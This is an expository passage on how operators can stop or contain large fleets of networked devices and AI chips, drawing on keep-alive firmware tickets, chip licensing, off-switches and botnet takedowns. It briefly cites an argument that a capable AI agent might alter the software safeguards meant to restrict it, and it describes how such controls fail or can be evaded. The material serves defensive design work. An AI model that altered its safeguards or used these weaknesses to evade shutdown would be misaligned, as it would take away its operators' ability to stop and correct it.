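An operator might try to steer the nodes instead of stopping them, by measuring what they do and sending corrections for as long as the unwanted behaviour lasts. Control theorists have proved a lower bound on the information this requires.

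A delivery robot that balances on two wheels might have a lean that doubles every tenth of a second unless the motors correct it. If a server controls the motors and knows the lean to within one degree, the uncertainty grows to two degrees after a tenth of a second. One bit of new information, whether the lean is in the left or right half of the possible range, cuts the uncertainty back to one degree. With less than one bit every tenth of a second, the uncertainty grows until the robot falls over. If the lean quadrupled in that time, the server would need two bits.

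The data-rate theorem makes this general. Let xₜ be a list of numbers that describes how far a system is from its desired state at step t, and let uₜ be the commands. The system develops as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where A describes how deviations develop by themselves and B how the commands change them. Each eigenvalue λ of A is the factor by which one pattern of deviation multiplies per step, and a pattern is unstable if the magnitude |λ| is greater than 1. To keep the system within bounds, the controller has to receive more than

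Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum covers only the unstable eigenvalues. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, trace the result through two decades of work and point out that stable patterns need almost no information, since they shrink without help.

A server might control three robots, two that balance on two wheels and one that has four. Without correction, the lean of each balancing robot doubles at each step, while the lean of the third halves. Their eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 0.5, so the server needs more than 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits per step. A thousand balancing robots would need more than a thousand bits per step. Kawan and Delvenne (2014), in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, proved that each system in a network of controllable linear systems has its own minimum data rate, and a surplus for one does not make up for a shortage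 at another.

A datacentre could easily handle a million bits ten times a second, which is only ten megabits a second. Delay is the bigger problem. Kawan and Delvenne assume that messages arrive instantly, and note that real delays raise the required data rate. A robot's lean could double 600 times in the minute between two of its logs.

The server can steer slow patterns that many robots share much more easily. Steering a charger queue that doubles every ten minutes takes only a tenth of a bit per minute, however many robots are in it, so one such queue in each of 300 cities would need about 30 bits a minute in total. These figures support the Stanford project's division of labour, in which the device handles balance and collision avoidance and planning is done centrally.

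The log must also contain the right information. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem, which covers the connection, to the measurements. The measurements must carry information about the unstable patterns at a rate at least equal to the same sum, and no later processing can make up a shortfall.

None of this limits a simple stop order, because the theorem concerns a system that stays unstable and needs correcting forever. A four-wheeled robot with its motors off stays where it is, so the sum is zero from then on. The server can send every node the same single bit, once, without knowing where any of them is.

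The exception is a node that becomes unstable when its motors lose power. A two-wheeled robot falls over, and a drone drops out of the air. These nodes need an onboard program that brings them to a safe state after the stop order arrives.

### Limits inside each node

A limit built into each node avoids the delays of reporting and delivery. A rate cap restricts how often the node may do something, such as contact a robot it has not dealt with before. A circuit breaker stops an activity when a measurement crosses a threshold.

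Moore and colleagues describe a proposal by Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard to cap the rate at which each machine connects to new machines. A cap on every machine could slow a worm by up to ten times without much effect on ordinary traffic, though growth would still be exponential. In the example of a stop that comes after an hour, lengthening the doubling time from ten minutes to 100 would limit the behaviour to 0.15% of the network instead of 6%. If the doubling time were 8.5 seconds, a tenfold slowdown would not be enough, because an hour would still allow 42 doublings.

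Caps work best against nodes that act far outside their normal range. Early in the outbreak, a machine infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 probes a second on average. A universal cap of ten a second would have made the worm 400 times slower and stretched its doubling time to nearly an hour, long enough for people to respond. The same cap would not slow the spread of a convention that AI agents pass on in their ordinary messages.

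A circuit breaker acts within a fraction of a second, but its effects can take hours to undo. Google Cloud (2026) traced an outage in July 2026 to a three-millisecond drop in supply voltage, after which one of the utility's protective breakers acted. Some Google services were interrupted for almost 15 hours.

Identical limits can also trip together. In Cloudflare's November outage, the software on each machine accepted at most 200 entries in the settings file. The bad file had more than 200, and machines all over the network crashed on reading it. The limit was a sensible precaution against running out of memory, but nobody had planned properly for what a machine should do on reaching it. Cloudflare's machines now keep the last settings that worked. A robot that reaches its booking limit could likewise keep its existing reservation and carry on, instead of halting in the street. The manufacturer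 could also vary the limits a little from robot to robot, so that they don't all trip in the same second.

Setting useful local limits still requires some foresight about what could go wrong. Every robot in the charger queue might stay within its limits on power, messages and processor time while their booking loop continues. A cap on early bookings would break the loop, but someone must first suspect that bookings could cause a problem. General caps on new contacts or messages require less foresight and give the server time to act.

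If the operator usually notices an unwanted behaviour once it has reached 1,000 of a million nodes, and then takes 40 minutes to stop it, as long as Google took to install its off switch, it can keep the behaviour to 1% of nodes only if the number affected takes at least 12 minutes to double. The caps have to be strict enough to guarantee that, and on busy days they will also delay some legitimate deliveries.

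## How shutdown through firmware works

A robot's operating system starts and stops its programs, so an operator could halt the robot by sending a command to the operating system, or even to the booking program. That would probably be enough for the charger queue, because the booking rule causes trouble but doesn't block commands. But the command does nothing if the software that should carry it out has crashed, or if an intruder has taken over the operating system and deleted the program that receives commands.

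Ma and Forzani (2026) argue in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that AI agents could make this problem worse. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and it runs in the same software as the safeguards meant to restrict it, so a capable agent might alter those safeguards. Ma and Forzani want the restrictions enforced in hardware, below any layer the AI can reach.

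In the update design by Moran and colleagues, a restart command reaches the bootloader only through ordinary software, even though firmware sits below the operating system. A timer that resets the robot without using that software would remove this dependence, provided the robot then starts trustworthy code.

### What a device can trust after a reset

A program that checks other programs is no help if someone has altered it too. The checks have to begin with something that no program can change, which engineers call a hardware root of trust. On a small device, this is typically a secret number unique to that device and a short piece of code in read-only memory that runs first after every reset.

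*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) describes protecting the secret with a latch, a simple circuit that software can lock but only a reset can open. The startup code reads the secret, derives cryptographic keys from it and locks the latch before any other program runs. Another latch makes part of the storage read-only, which keeps the startup code intact even if an intruder later gains full control of the robot.

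In secure boot, each program checks the signature on the next one before starting it. If a check fails, the device does not start. This keeps altered firmware from running, but it can also leave a robot stuck on the pavement until a technician arrives.

A valid signature does not show that firmware is recent. RFC 9019, by Moran and colleagues, addresses this with a version sequence in the manifest, but it is an informational document that manufacturers are free to ignore. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a common hardware defence, a ratchet that stores the lowest version the device will accept and can only be raised. A device will still accept a flawed signed release until its ratchet moves past that version, so an operator who repairs a flaw has to raise the ratchet as well as install the new firmware.

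### How a device proves what it is running

Attestation lets the server find out which software a device started. In the scheme that Xu and colleagues use, the startup code computes a fingerprint of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It combines this fingerprint with the device's secret to produce a signing key, so altered firmware gets a different key. The server then sends a random number, or nonce, for the firmware to sign, and uses a new one each time so that an intruder can't replay an old answer.

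The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) defines the usual terms for remote attestation. The robot is the "attester" and its signed message is "evidence". A "verifier" checks the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. For example, a bank's computer, as relying party, might refuse to deal with a machine that is not in a known good state. In a robot fleet, the operator's server could be both verifier and relying party.

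Attestation alone leaves the operator with a list of compromised robots and no way to make them do anything about it.

### Permission that runs out

Xu and colleagues set a stronger goal, which they call dominance. A server dominates a device if it can force the device to run any code the server chooses within a bounded time. For a traffic light, the bound might be an hour. The server could contain a faulty light with a temporary program that flashes red until a repair exists, and repair it by installing corrected firmware.

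Many devices already have a watchdog timer, which counts down and resets the device unless software keeps restarting the count. It catches crashes, but a hostile program can restart the count forever. In CIDER, the system that Xu and colleagues built, the timer accepts only tickets that the server has signed. The robot goes through these steps:

1. After a reset, the startup code derives its keys and locks the secret. If the robot has stored a valid update, the code installs it and resets again.
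2. It looks for a boot ticket, the server's permission to start the present firmware one more time.
3. If the ticket is valid, the startup code makes sure its own storage is locked, starts the timer and hands control to the firmware.
4. If there is no valid ticket, it starts a small recovery program instead. This contacts the server, fetches either a boot ticket or new firmware, and resets the robot.
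5. While the firmware runs, it regularly asks the timer for a nonce and sends it to the server with its attestation. The server replies with a deferral ticket, which postpones the reset by a stated number of seconds.
6. If the server refuses further tickets, the timer runs out and resets the robot.

The ordinary firmware fetches the tickets but does not need to be trusted, because if it stops cooperating, the timer expires and the device resets. Cooperative firmware has access to the timer's expiry time, so it can put the device into a safe state before a reset.

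The boot ticket removes the need for a network connection at every start, but it delays a forced stop. Suppose deferral tickets last an hour and each reset also sets the timer to an hour. If the server refuses all tickets just after a robot has renewed its deferral ticket, the robot runs for an hour, resets, finds the boot ticket it already holds, and runs the same firmware for up to another hour. The recovery program takes over only at the next reset. Xu and colleagues suggest shortening the timer's starting value to compensate. Starting it at ten minutes reduces the worst case from two hours to 70 minutes.

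Even 70 minutes is slow compared with how fast the behaviours considered earlier spread. If the operator acts when 1,000 of a million robots are affected, tickets alone would keep the behaviour below 1% of robots only if the number affected took at least 21 minutes to double.

### What the tickets cost

Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three boards, priced from about $15 to $240. No microcontroller then had the kind of timer they needed, so they attached a separate one with a chip that cost less than $3 in volume. They ran standard software such as Windows and Debian on the two larger boards and saw no interference, with tickets every 15 seconds in short tests and every four hours in day-long ones.

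A timer chip of that kind is about as complex as the smallest devices it would protect. Huber, Hristozov and colleagues therefore built the timer in software (*The Lazarus Effect*, 2020). Their system, Lazarus, uses TrustZone, a feature of many ARM processors that gives a small amount of trusted code its own memory, which ordinary programs can't access. They tested it with a traffic-light controller and a temperature sensor on a microcontroller from a class that costs from cents to a few dollars.

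| Board and system | Added start time with a boot ticket | Without one | With new firmware | Running cost at one ticket a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge, CIDER | 0.27 s | 5.4 s | 14.6 s | 0.28% |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, CIDER | 0.48 s | 7.4 s | 19.5 s | 0.32% |
| Nucleo-L476RG, CIDER | 4.3 s | 17.5 s | 30.2 s | 0.64% |
| NXP LPC55S69, Lazarus | 1.4 s | 3.4 s | 15.7 s | 0.80% |

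If a device fetches a ticket once a day, the runtime overhead of Lazarus falls to 0.001%. Lazarus takes up about 93 kilobytes of permanent storage, 14% of the chip's total, and 8 kilobytes of working memory. The load on the server also looks manageable, because requesting and receiving a ticket takes 288 bytes. A million robots that each fetched one a minute would exchange about 4.8 megabytes a second with the server.

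Larger firmware files would take longer than the times reported in these tests, which used files of only 4 kilobytes for CIDER and 58 kilobytes for Lazarus. The Lazarus board's Wi-Fi link carried about 14 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a 10-megabyte file for a Linux robot would take about 12 minutes.

Lazarus also guards against sabotage that CIDER did not address. A hostile program could put the chip into a sleep so deep that the timer stops, or wear out the flash memory by writing to it repeatedly. Lazarus routes sleep and write requests through trusted code, which blocks sleep modes that would stop the timer and limits the number of writes.

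The two systems do not fully work as claimed. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) shows that an attacker can easily make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets. An attack through a weakness in the trusted firmware could be worse, because it might also block recovery. The paper's redesign adds one startup mode that determines whether a network fault or an attack caused the problem, and another that keeps a minimal program running in the meantime. Under network attack, the redesign raises device availability from 1.66% to 99.95%, counting time spent in the minimal program.

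A device that stops when its tickets fail is behaving as intended if containment is the only goal. The 1.66% should still concern an operator, because it means someone who can disrupt the tickets can keep a healthy fleet switched off.

### When the connection fails

A robot that loses contact with the server, for example in a tunnel, does not receive a stop command. It keeps running and can still pass a bad booking habit to its neighbours by direct radio. Under a keep-alive rule, the robot needs signals from the server to renew its ticket, so it stops when the ticket runs out, even if nothing is wrong with it.

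How often this happens depends mostly on how long a ticket lasts. Suppose each of a million robots loses its signal once a day, and that these gaps last five minutes on average, with an exponential distribution. Each robot renews its ticket every minute, so it has nearly a full ticket when a gap begins. The share of gaps that outlast a ticket of L minutes is then e^(−L/5).

| Ticket length | Healthy robots stopped each day | Time a misbehaving robot can run on after the server refuses |
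|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 135,000 | Up to 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | About 2,500 | Up to 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | About 6 | Up to 60 minutes |

The last column leaves out the extra run that a boot ticket allows. Half an hour looks like a fair compromise, but the figures are based on the assumption that robots lose contact independently. If a city's mobile network fails for two hours, every robot in the city stops, whichever of these lengths the operator chooses.

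Stopping can be less disruptive if a device keeps some of its functions. Xu and colleagues suggest that a device that can't reach the server should start a "safe mode", a limited version of its software with the network switched off. A lift would keep carrying passengers but lose its remote diagnostics. A delivery robot could move slowly to the edge of the pavement and wait there, while the timer restarts it occasionally to try the server again. A sensor that only sends data to the server can wait without causing harm.

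An operator can use both methods. A stop command reaches most of the fleet in seconds, and refusing to issue new tickets eventually stops robots that missed the command or did not act on it. Each ticket can then last fairly long, because the tickets are only a backup.

### Programmed death

In 2005, Roy Sterritt and Michael Hinchey applied a similar idea to software agents. They called it apoptosis, after the biological term for programmed cell death. An agent needs a continuing "stay-alive" signal and terminates when that signal is withdrawn.

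The NASA patent *Systems, Methods and Apparatus for Quiesence of Autonomic Safety Devices* (Hinchey and Sterritt, 2011) applies the scheme to devices such as smoke detectors, which can themselves start a fire if their electronics fail. Each device reports on its own health and its surroundings. A supervising program analyses the reports and keeps sending the stay-alive signal unless it finds an alarm condition from which the device cannot recover.

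The patent also describes a milder "stay-awake" signal. Withdrawing it makes the device inactive for a set time or until a difficult situation has passed. This would suit the charger queue, where the operator wants the robots to wait for an hour and has no reason to disable them.

In one of the patent's flowcharts, the supervisor checks for emergent behaviour before deciding whether to send the signal. The check is a single box in the flowchart, but it would have to deal with everything that makes emergent behaviour hard to find in a log, including false alarms.

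Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, proposed much the same for AI datacentres in 2026. He told Hall that each chip could contain a keep-alive signal: "Every minute, some message must come in." Without the message, the system would not operate. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected in the same article that the idea of a single switch does not describe what it would take to stop such interconnected technologies. A one-minute limit would also be severe, because a datacentre that lost contact with the authorities for two minutes would shut down unless its chips had some equivalent of safe mode.

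### Licences and off-switches for AI chips

Petrie has designed two such mechanisms for AI chips in detail, but only on paper. Their purpose differs from that of a fleet operator's switch, because a regulator may want to stop the chips' owner.

The 2024 design is a minimal version of offline licensing, an idea from earlier reports on controlling AI computing. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature and the name, and accepts the licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has used. The chip then counts down the allowed cycles as it works and halts at zero. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. The chip needs no live connection, because its owner can request licences by email and load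 them by hand.

In an emergency, the regulator would stop issuing licences and the chips would fall idle over the following days. This might halt a long training run, but it is far too slow for anything that spreads between machines in minutes. Owners could also save up licences. Petrie would discourage this by having chips attest that they have used their old licences before they get more.

Firmware shutdown is attractive because it might work on chips already in use. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documents that its H100 chip has the necessary secure boot and rollback protection, but he could not tell how much protected memory is left to record used licences. He estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Governments would then have to persuade or compel owners to install the firmware.

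*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes similar features, including chips that lock themselves when someone moves them to an unauthorised place. It presents these features as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not as perfect security.

To resist more determined opponents, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of copies of the switch into the chip's circuits. Each copy, called a "security block", controls a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. The block starts with an allowance of zero, generates its own nonce, and works only after it receives a licence signed for that nonce. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

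The design relies on having many blocks. An attacker usually needs to find only one hole in a computer's security, but a thief who wants to use these chips would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie uses a keep-alive rule because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection. The licences would last for days so that a network failure would not stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

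*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares these scattered blocks with a proposal to put all enforcement in a single processor inside a tamper-proof case. The single processor is easier to protect physically, but if an attacker compromises it, the whole scheme fails.

Ma and Forzani propose slowing a chip down instead of stopping it. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, they reduced the resources available to parts of its memory system, such as a cache that all the processor cores share. Cutting a resource to an eighth lowered performance on typical AI workloads by up to 80%. If a behaviour's spread among AI agents were limited only by their computing speed, an 80% cut would make its doubling time five times as long. That could give an operator an hour to investigate instead of twelve minutes, and a mistaken slowdown would disrupt far less than a mistaken shutdown.

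*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware mechanisms for monitoring or restricting chips its lowest readiness grade, for technology that lacks even working prototypes. It gives datacentre-level controls its highest grade. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani still described enforcement in chips as largely a matter of policy proposals. Ticket systems for small devices have working prototypes and measured overhead, while the mechanisms for AI chips, which attract most of the discussion, have neither.

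### Flaws, old devices and screwdrivers

These schemes depend on a core of trusted code, which may itself have flaws. CIDER has about 23,000 lines of code on the device. Xu and colleagues reduce the risk by checking every ticket and update with a formally verified cryptographic library, and by treating the recovery program's network code as untrusted. The system in *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices* (Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues, 2021) has about 600,000 lines of trusted code. If an intruder compromises that code, the operator can no longer recover the device remotely.

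Repairing trusted code is difficult because a device's keys depend on a fingerprint of its startup software. Changing that software changes the device's identity, so the server no longer recognises it. Huber and colleagues solved this with an extra secret, shared by the device and the server from the start, which the device can use after an update to prove its earlier identity.

Old devices are a harder problem because many lack the necessary hardware. Lazarus needs a processor with a protected area for trusted code. CIDER can add its timer to an existing board, but someone has to open the device. On the Raspberry Pi module, resetting the processor didn't reset the storage chip, so the write lock stayed on, and Xu and colleagues had to solder a wire between the two. An operator could specify that wire for its next model, but adding it to a million robots already on the streets would be a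 large project.

CIDER and Lazarus also assume that attackers cannot touch the device. That is reasonable for internet attacks, which can reach thousands of machines at once, but delivery robots spend all day within reach of strangers. A thief with tools might disconnect an external timer, though one altered robot poses little threat to a fleet unless it can influence the others. Petrie considers a larger attacker, a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Thousands of separate blocks on each chip would make it expensive to alter.

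### Approved firmware that misbehaves

None of these precautions helps the server detect an emergent failure. Every robot in the charger queue would pass attestation, because each is running the firmware the operator approved, including the faulty booking rule. A server that issued tickets based on the fingerprint would keep renewing them while the ambulance bay filled up.

The fingerprint can also miss an attack. Huber and colleagues point out that an intruder might take control by changing data that the firmware reads later, such as a configuration file, without changing the program itself. The server can still force a reset by refusing the next ticket and then install a repair, but only once someone has noticed the attack by other means, because attestation will not reveal it.

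Röckl and colleagues try to give the server more information. In their prototype, each service on a device runs in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. A trusted program inspects the running service and includes its findings in the request for a ticket. The request then describes what the software is doing, as well as which file the device started. Each request still covers only one device, so the server would have to compare requests from many robots to find a queue.

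Their design can also reset a single virtual machine while the rest of the device keeps running. If a robot ran its booking program in one virtual machine and its driving software in another, the operator could replace the booking rule while the robot drove out of the ambulance bay.

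## Whether a shutdown order reaches every node

Any stop command will fail to reach some devices. Fleet operators publish little about how many of their devices obey such commands, so some of the best evidence comes from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Police have stopped several botnets by taking over the central server and sending an order through the botnet's own update channel. A fleet operator would do much the same under the proposal.

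### Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as a program that stole bank details and later installed other criminals' software on the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in several countries took control of its servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators had identified the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020.

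In January, police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded during an update that Emotet's developers had already programmed. The file cut the computers off from the criminals, which in effect contained the botnet, but it did not delete Emotet right away. Hasherezade and Segura (2021) took the file apart and found that it checked the date first. The deletion date was 25 April. An early report gave it as 25 March, but the code counts months from zero. German police told SearchSecurity that they needed to identify the affected systems and collect evidence (*Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*).

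It is unclear how many computers removed Emotet. German police counted more than 50,000 systems redirected to their servers, though that figure may not be worldwide. *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (Arghire, 2021) mentions roughly a million computers. Segura told Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices* that police would know how many machines had fetched the file, but not how many had run the uninstaller. Some antivirus programs may have blocked it.

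On 14 November 2021, the security blog cyber.wtf (2021) saw a new version of Emotet arriving through TrickBot, another botnet. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that TrickBot was installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. The police file had left other malware in place. Security companies had disabled 94% of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the following 11 months.

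An operator could make the same mistake by stopping every robot but overlooking a connected system. For example, if the charging company's software kept all the early reservations, the queue might form again as soon as the robots restarted.

### PlugX

PlugX is a family of malware for controlling other people's computers. One version, which US prosecutors say the Chinese government paid a hacking group to develop, also copies itself onto USB sticks. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for the internet address of one of its inactive control servers. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that about 1,000 requests a second began to arrive from infected computers. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself and did not check who was sending it, so one short reply, identical for every computer, was enough to trigger the deletion.

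Getting legal permission took much longer. The U.S. Department of Justice reports in *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* that officials obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, they had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. In *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, Schneier (2025) quotes the FBI as saying that at least 45,000 US internet addresses had exchanged messages with the control server since September 2023.

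The operation may have reached more than 9% of its targets, because one machine can have many addresses. Many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time, so one laptop can appear in the records as dozens of addresses. Sekoia saw 2.5 million addresses in six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect on the Zeus botnet, which gives each infected computer an identifier. In 24 hours, the study recorded 193,495 addresses but only about 140,000 identifiers.

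Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of computers, because all the computers in an office may share one address. Microsoft logged nearly 1.3 million addresses from the Citadel botnet in a week, but counted more than 1.9 million computers when it also used a second identifying detail. PlugX has no identifiers, so nobody can correct its figures this way. A fleet operator can track its robots much more reliably, because it can give each one its own cryptographic key and keep a list of those that should answer.

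The delete command removes PlugX from a computer but not from an infected USB stick, which can reinfect the computer or carry the worm to one that is never online and so cannot receive the command. Sekoia designed a program that would clean both the computer and the stick, but it works only if the stick is plugged in at the time, and it rearranges the owner's files. Aimé and Meslay called the worm "nearly unstoppable". They did not know the status of three other control servers.

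A separate operation, run in ten countries under French supervision, sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. That is almost 11 per address. Shared addresses and reinfection from USB sticks might each explain some of the repetition.

### Botnets without a central server

Some criminals responded to takedowns by no longer using a central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected computer keeps a list of others, and the computers pass commands to one another. Rossow and colleagues tested how well the peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012 would withstand an attack.

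Even finding the computers was hard. A crawler is a program that requests each computer's list of other computers in the network and then contacts those. In the main comparison, crawlers could not reach 60% to 87% of the computers they learned about, because those computers were behind firewalls or similar barriers. In the larger of two networks run by the Sality malware, the crawler found 22,351 addresses in a day. A sensor, which is a fake member that waits for others to contact it, recorded 912,090.

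An outsider also could not tell these computers to delete the malware, because all the active botnets accepted only commands signed with the criminals' secret key. The remaining option was to isolate the computers by "sinkholing", which replaces the entries in their peer lists with machines that the defenders control. As a defence against this, a computer infected with Zeus that went a week without an update tried a set of fixed addresses, and then some of the 1,000 website names that the malware generated each week. Sality protected peers that had a record of answering correctly, and Rossow and colleagues judged it "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

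Defenders isolated Sality on 31 August 2026. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that each infected computer checked its peers every 40 minutes and dropped those that stopped responding. CrowdStrike used this routine to invalidate the real entries in the computers' peer lists and insert its own machines. It began with the publicly reachable computers that held the network together. It could not contact most infected computers because they were behind firewalls, so it waited for them to contact one of its machines and then emptied their lists.

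The operation against Sality cut off more than 15,000 computers but did not remove the malware already installed on them, which kept running. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that Tillmann Werner, who had worked on the 2013 study, called the operation CrowdStrike's most complex botnet takeover. The operator is still at large. Sality had probably lost most of its computers before the operation, since the 2012 sensors recorded about a million addresses in a day.

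### What carries over to a fleet

The contrast supports central control. Police who controlled the server could make the malware delete itself, while Sality's opponents had to study its protocol in detail and could only isolate the infected computers.

But an operator cannot use these cases to estimate what share of a fleet would shut down when ordered. An operator ought to do better than the outsiders who stopped the criminals' botnets, because it has the signing keys, knows the design, needs no warrant and can rehearse. On the other hand, the software that received the police's orders was working as its developers intended, which may not be true during an emergent failure. Failed takedowns may also get less publicity than successful ones.

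The delivery robots resemble both kinds of botnet. They take orders from a server, as Emotet's computers did, but can also copy unwanted booking behaviour from each other. The operator could use the direct links between robots to relay a signed stop order to those without a mobile signal. Rossow and colleagues found that three botnets checked signatures but would still accept an old command that someone had recorded and sent again. A relayed stop order would therefore need a sequence number and an expiry time, or someone could stop the fleet by resending an old order.

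### Silent nodes

Suppose the operator orders a million robots to park, and 995,000 confirm that they have. Some of the other 5,000 may have parked and then lost their signal. Others may have flat batteries, or may never have received the order and still be driving. The server can't tell these cases apart because it receives no message from any of these robots.

Waiting longer helps, but it cannot settle the matter if there is no limit on how long a message may take. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved this for a group of computers that must all agree on one value, such as "stop" or "continue". If one computer may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the working computers will ever reach a decision, even if every message eventually arrives.

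The decision can come to depend on a computer that has stopped responding. If the others wait for it, they will wait forever if it has crashed, but if they go ahead and it was only slow, it may already have acted on a different decision. Any procedure that never risks such a disagreement can remain undecided forever if the delays are unlucky enough.

A stop order doesn't require the robots to agree on anything, so the theorem does not prevent a server from stopping every node. But as in the theorem's setting, the server can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one by its silence, so it may stop every node and still be unable to confirm it.

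In 1996 Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg showed that computers can reach agreement even if their failure detector makes mistakes. The detector keeps a list of computers it suspects have crashed. It must eventually suspect every computer that has crashed, but it may wrongly suspect working ones for a while. Agreement is possible if more than half the computers keep working and, from some point on, at least one of these is never suspected. In practice, a detector can suspect any computer that misses a deadline, and allow more time whenever a suspected computer turns out to be working.

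A website that mistakes a slow machine for a crashed one usually just sends the work elsewhere, but an operator who wrongly assumes that a silent robot has stopped may leave it blocking an ambulance bay. The operator should count silent robots as running until there is evidence that they are not. With keep-alive signals, a long enough silence is evidence that a robot has stopped, provided the timer works.

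Repeating the order also reduces the uncertainty. If each robot loses its signal once a day for an average of five minutes, about 3,500 of a million are out of contact at any moment. With the same exponential distribution of gaps, about 470 of them would still be out of contact after ten minutes, and fewer than ten after half an hour. Any robots still out of contact after that probably have some other problem, and someone may have to look for them.

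### The five thousand that remain

If 99.5% of a million robots shut down when ordered, 5,000 keep running. The 99.5% is an assumed average over the whole fleet, and the rate could be much lower among the robots that most need to be stopped. Suppose 1,000 robots are misbehaving, and the misbehaviour also blocks the program that receives orders. All 1,000 could keep running even if the other 99.9% of the fleet shut down. A drill on an ordinary day would not reveal this problem, because the robots tested would be working normally.

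Whether 5,000 robots can keep a behaviour going depends on what sustains it. A retry storm needs many requests, so it should die out when only 0.5% of the clients are left. A behaviour that passes from robot to robot would spread more slowly. If robots meet at random and the other 995,000 are switched off, only one encounter in 200 is with a robot that is still running. By the growth equation used earlier, a doubling time of ten minutes would become about 33 hours.

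In practice, the robots that a shutdown order misses are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If a mobile network has failed, most of the 5,000 may be in one city, where they meet each other as often as before. In the original example, the operator's limit for the crowd at the chargers was also 5,000 robots, so a shutdown that worked almost everywhere could still fail where it was needed.

The robots that missed the shutdown order become more dangerous when the operator restarts the fleet without fixing the cause of the unwanted behaviour. The table assumes that these robots all still have the behaviour, that all the others restart at once with the old software, and that the ratio of affected to unaffected robots doubles every ten minutes.

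| Share that obeyed | Robots left running | Time after restart until half the fleet is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50,000 | 42 minutes |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 99.99% | 100 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| All but one robot | 1 | 3 hours 19 minutes |

Tracking down 4,999 of the 5,000 robots would gain the operator only about two hours. The operator would do better to keep the fleet parked until it has a booking rule that does not pick up the behaviour from other robots.

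Restarting a small batch first can make matters worse if the behaviour is a convention, as in the naming game, where a committed minority had to make up at least 2% of the group to convert the rest. Five thousand robots still running are only 0.5% of the full fleet, but if the operator restarts 10,000 others as a test, the 5,000 become a third of all the robots running. To keep them below 2%, the operator would have to restart more than 245,000 in the first batch, which is too many for a cautious test.

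The operator can work around this by isolating the remaining 5,000 robots, much as CrowdStrike isolated Sality's computers. Each restarted robot would accept bookings and warnings only from robots with a new certificate, which the server issues after confirming that they have the repaired software. The 5,000 could then no longer influence the others through messages, but they could still block a pavement or occupy a charger until someone collected them.

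## The harm a shutdown or a captured server can do

Shutting down delivery robots replaces one harm with another, because a stopped robot still takes up space on the pavement and its parcels don't arrive. Whether a shutdown does more good than harm depends on where the robots stop and who can order it.

### Off is not always safe

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped node does no harm, such as a car parked off the road. Engineers who build driverless cars use a similar term, "minimal risk condition", for a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to this concept. He thinks the San Francisco blackout shows why it needs one, because Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections and active traffic lanes.

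Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest a more demanding test for safe shutdown, which they describe as "entering a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". A car that has stopped on an elevated road with a passenger inside fails this test, because the passenger can't safely get out and a tow truck has to get through the jam the car is causing.

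Cutting the power is safe for some devices but not for others. An electric lock on a fire exit should open when it loses power, while one on a medicine cupboard should stay locked. Shutting down a home battery during a power cut may also turn off someone's oxygen machine.

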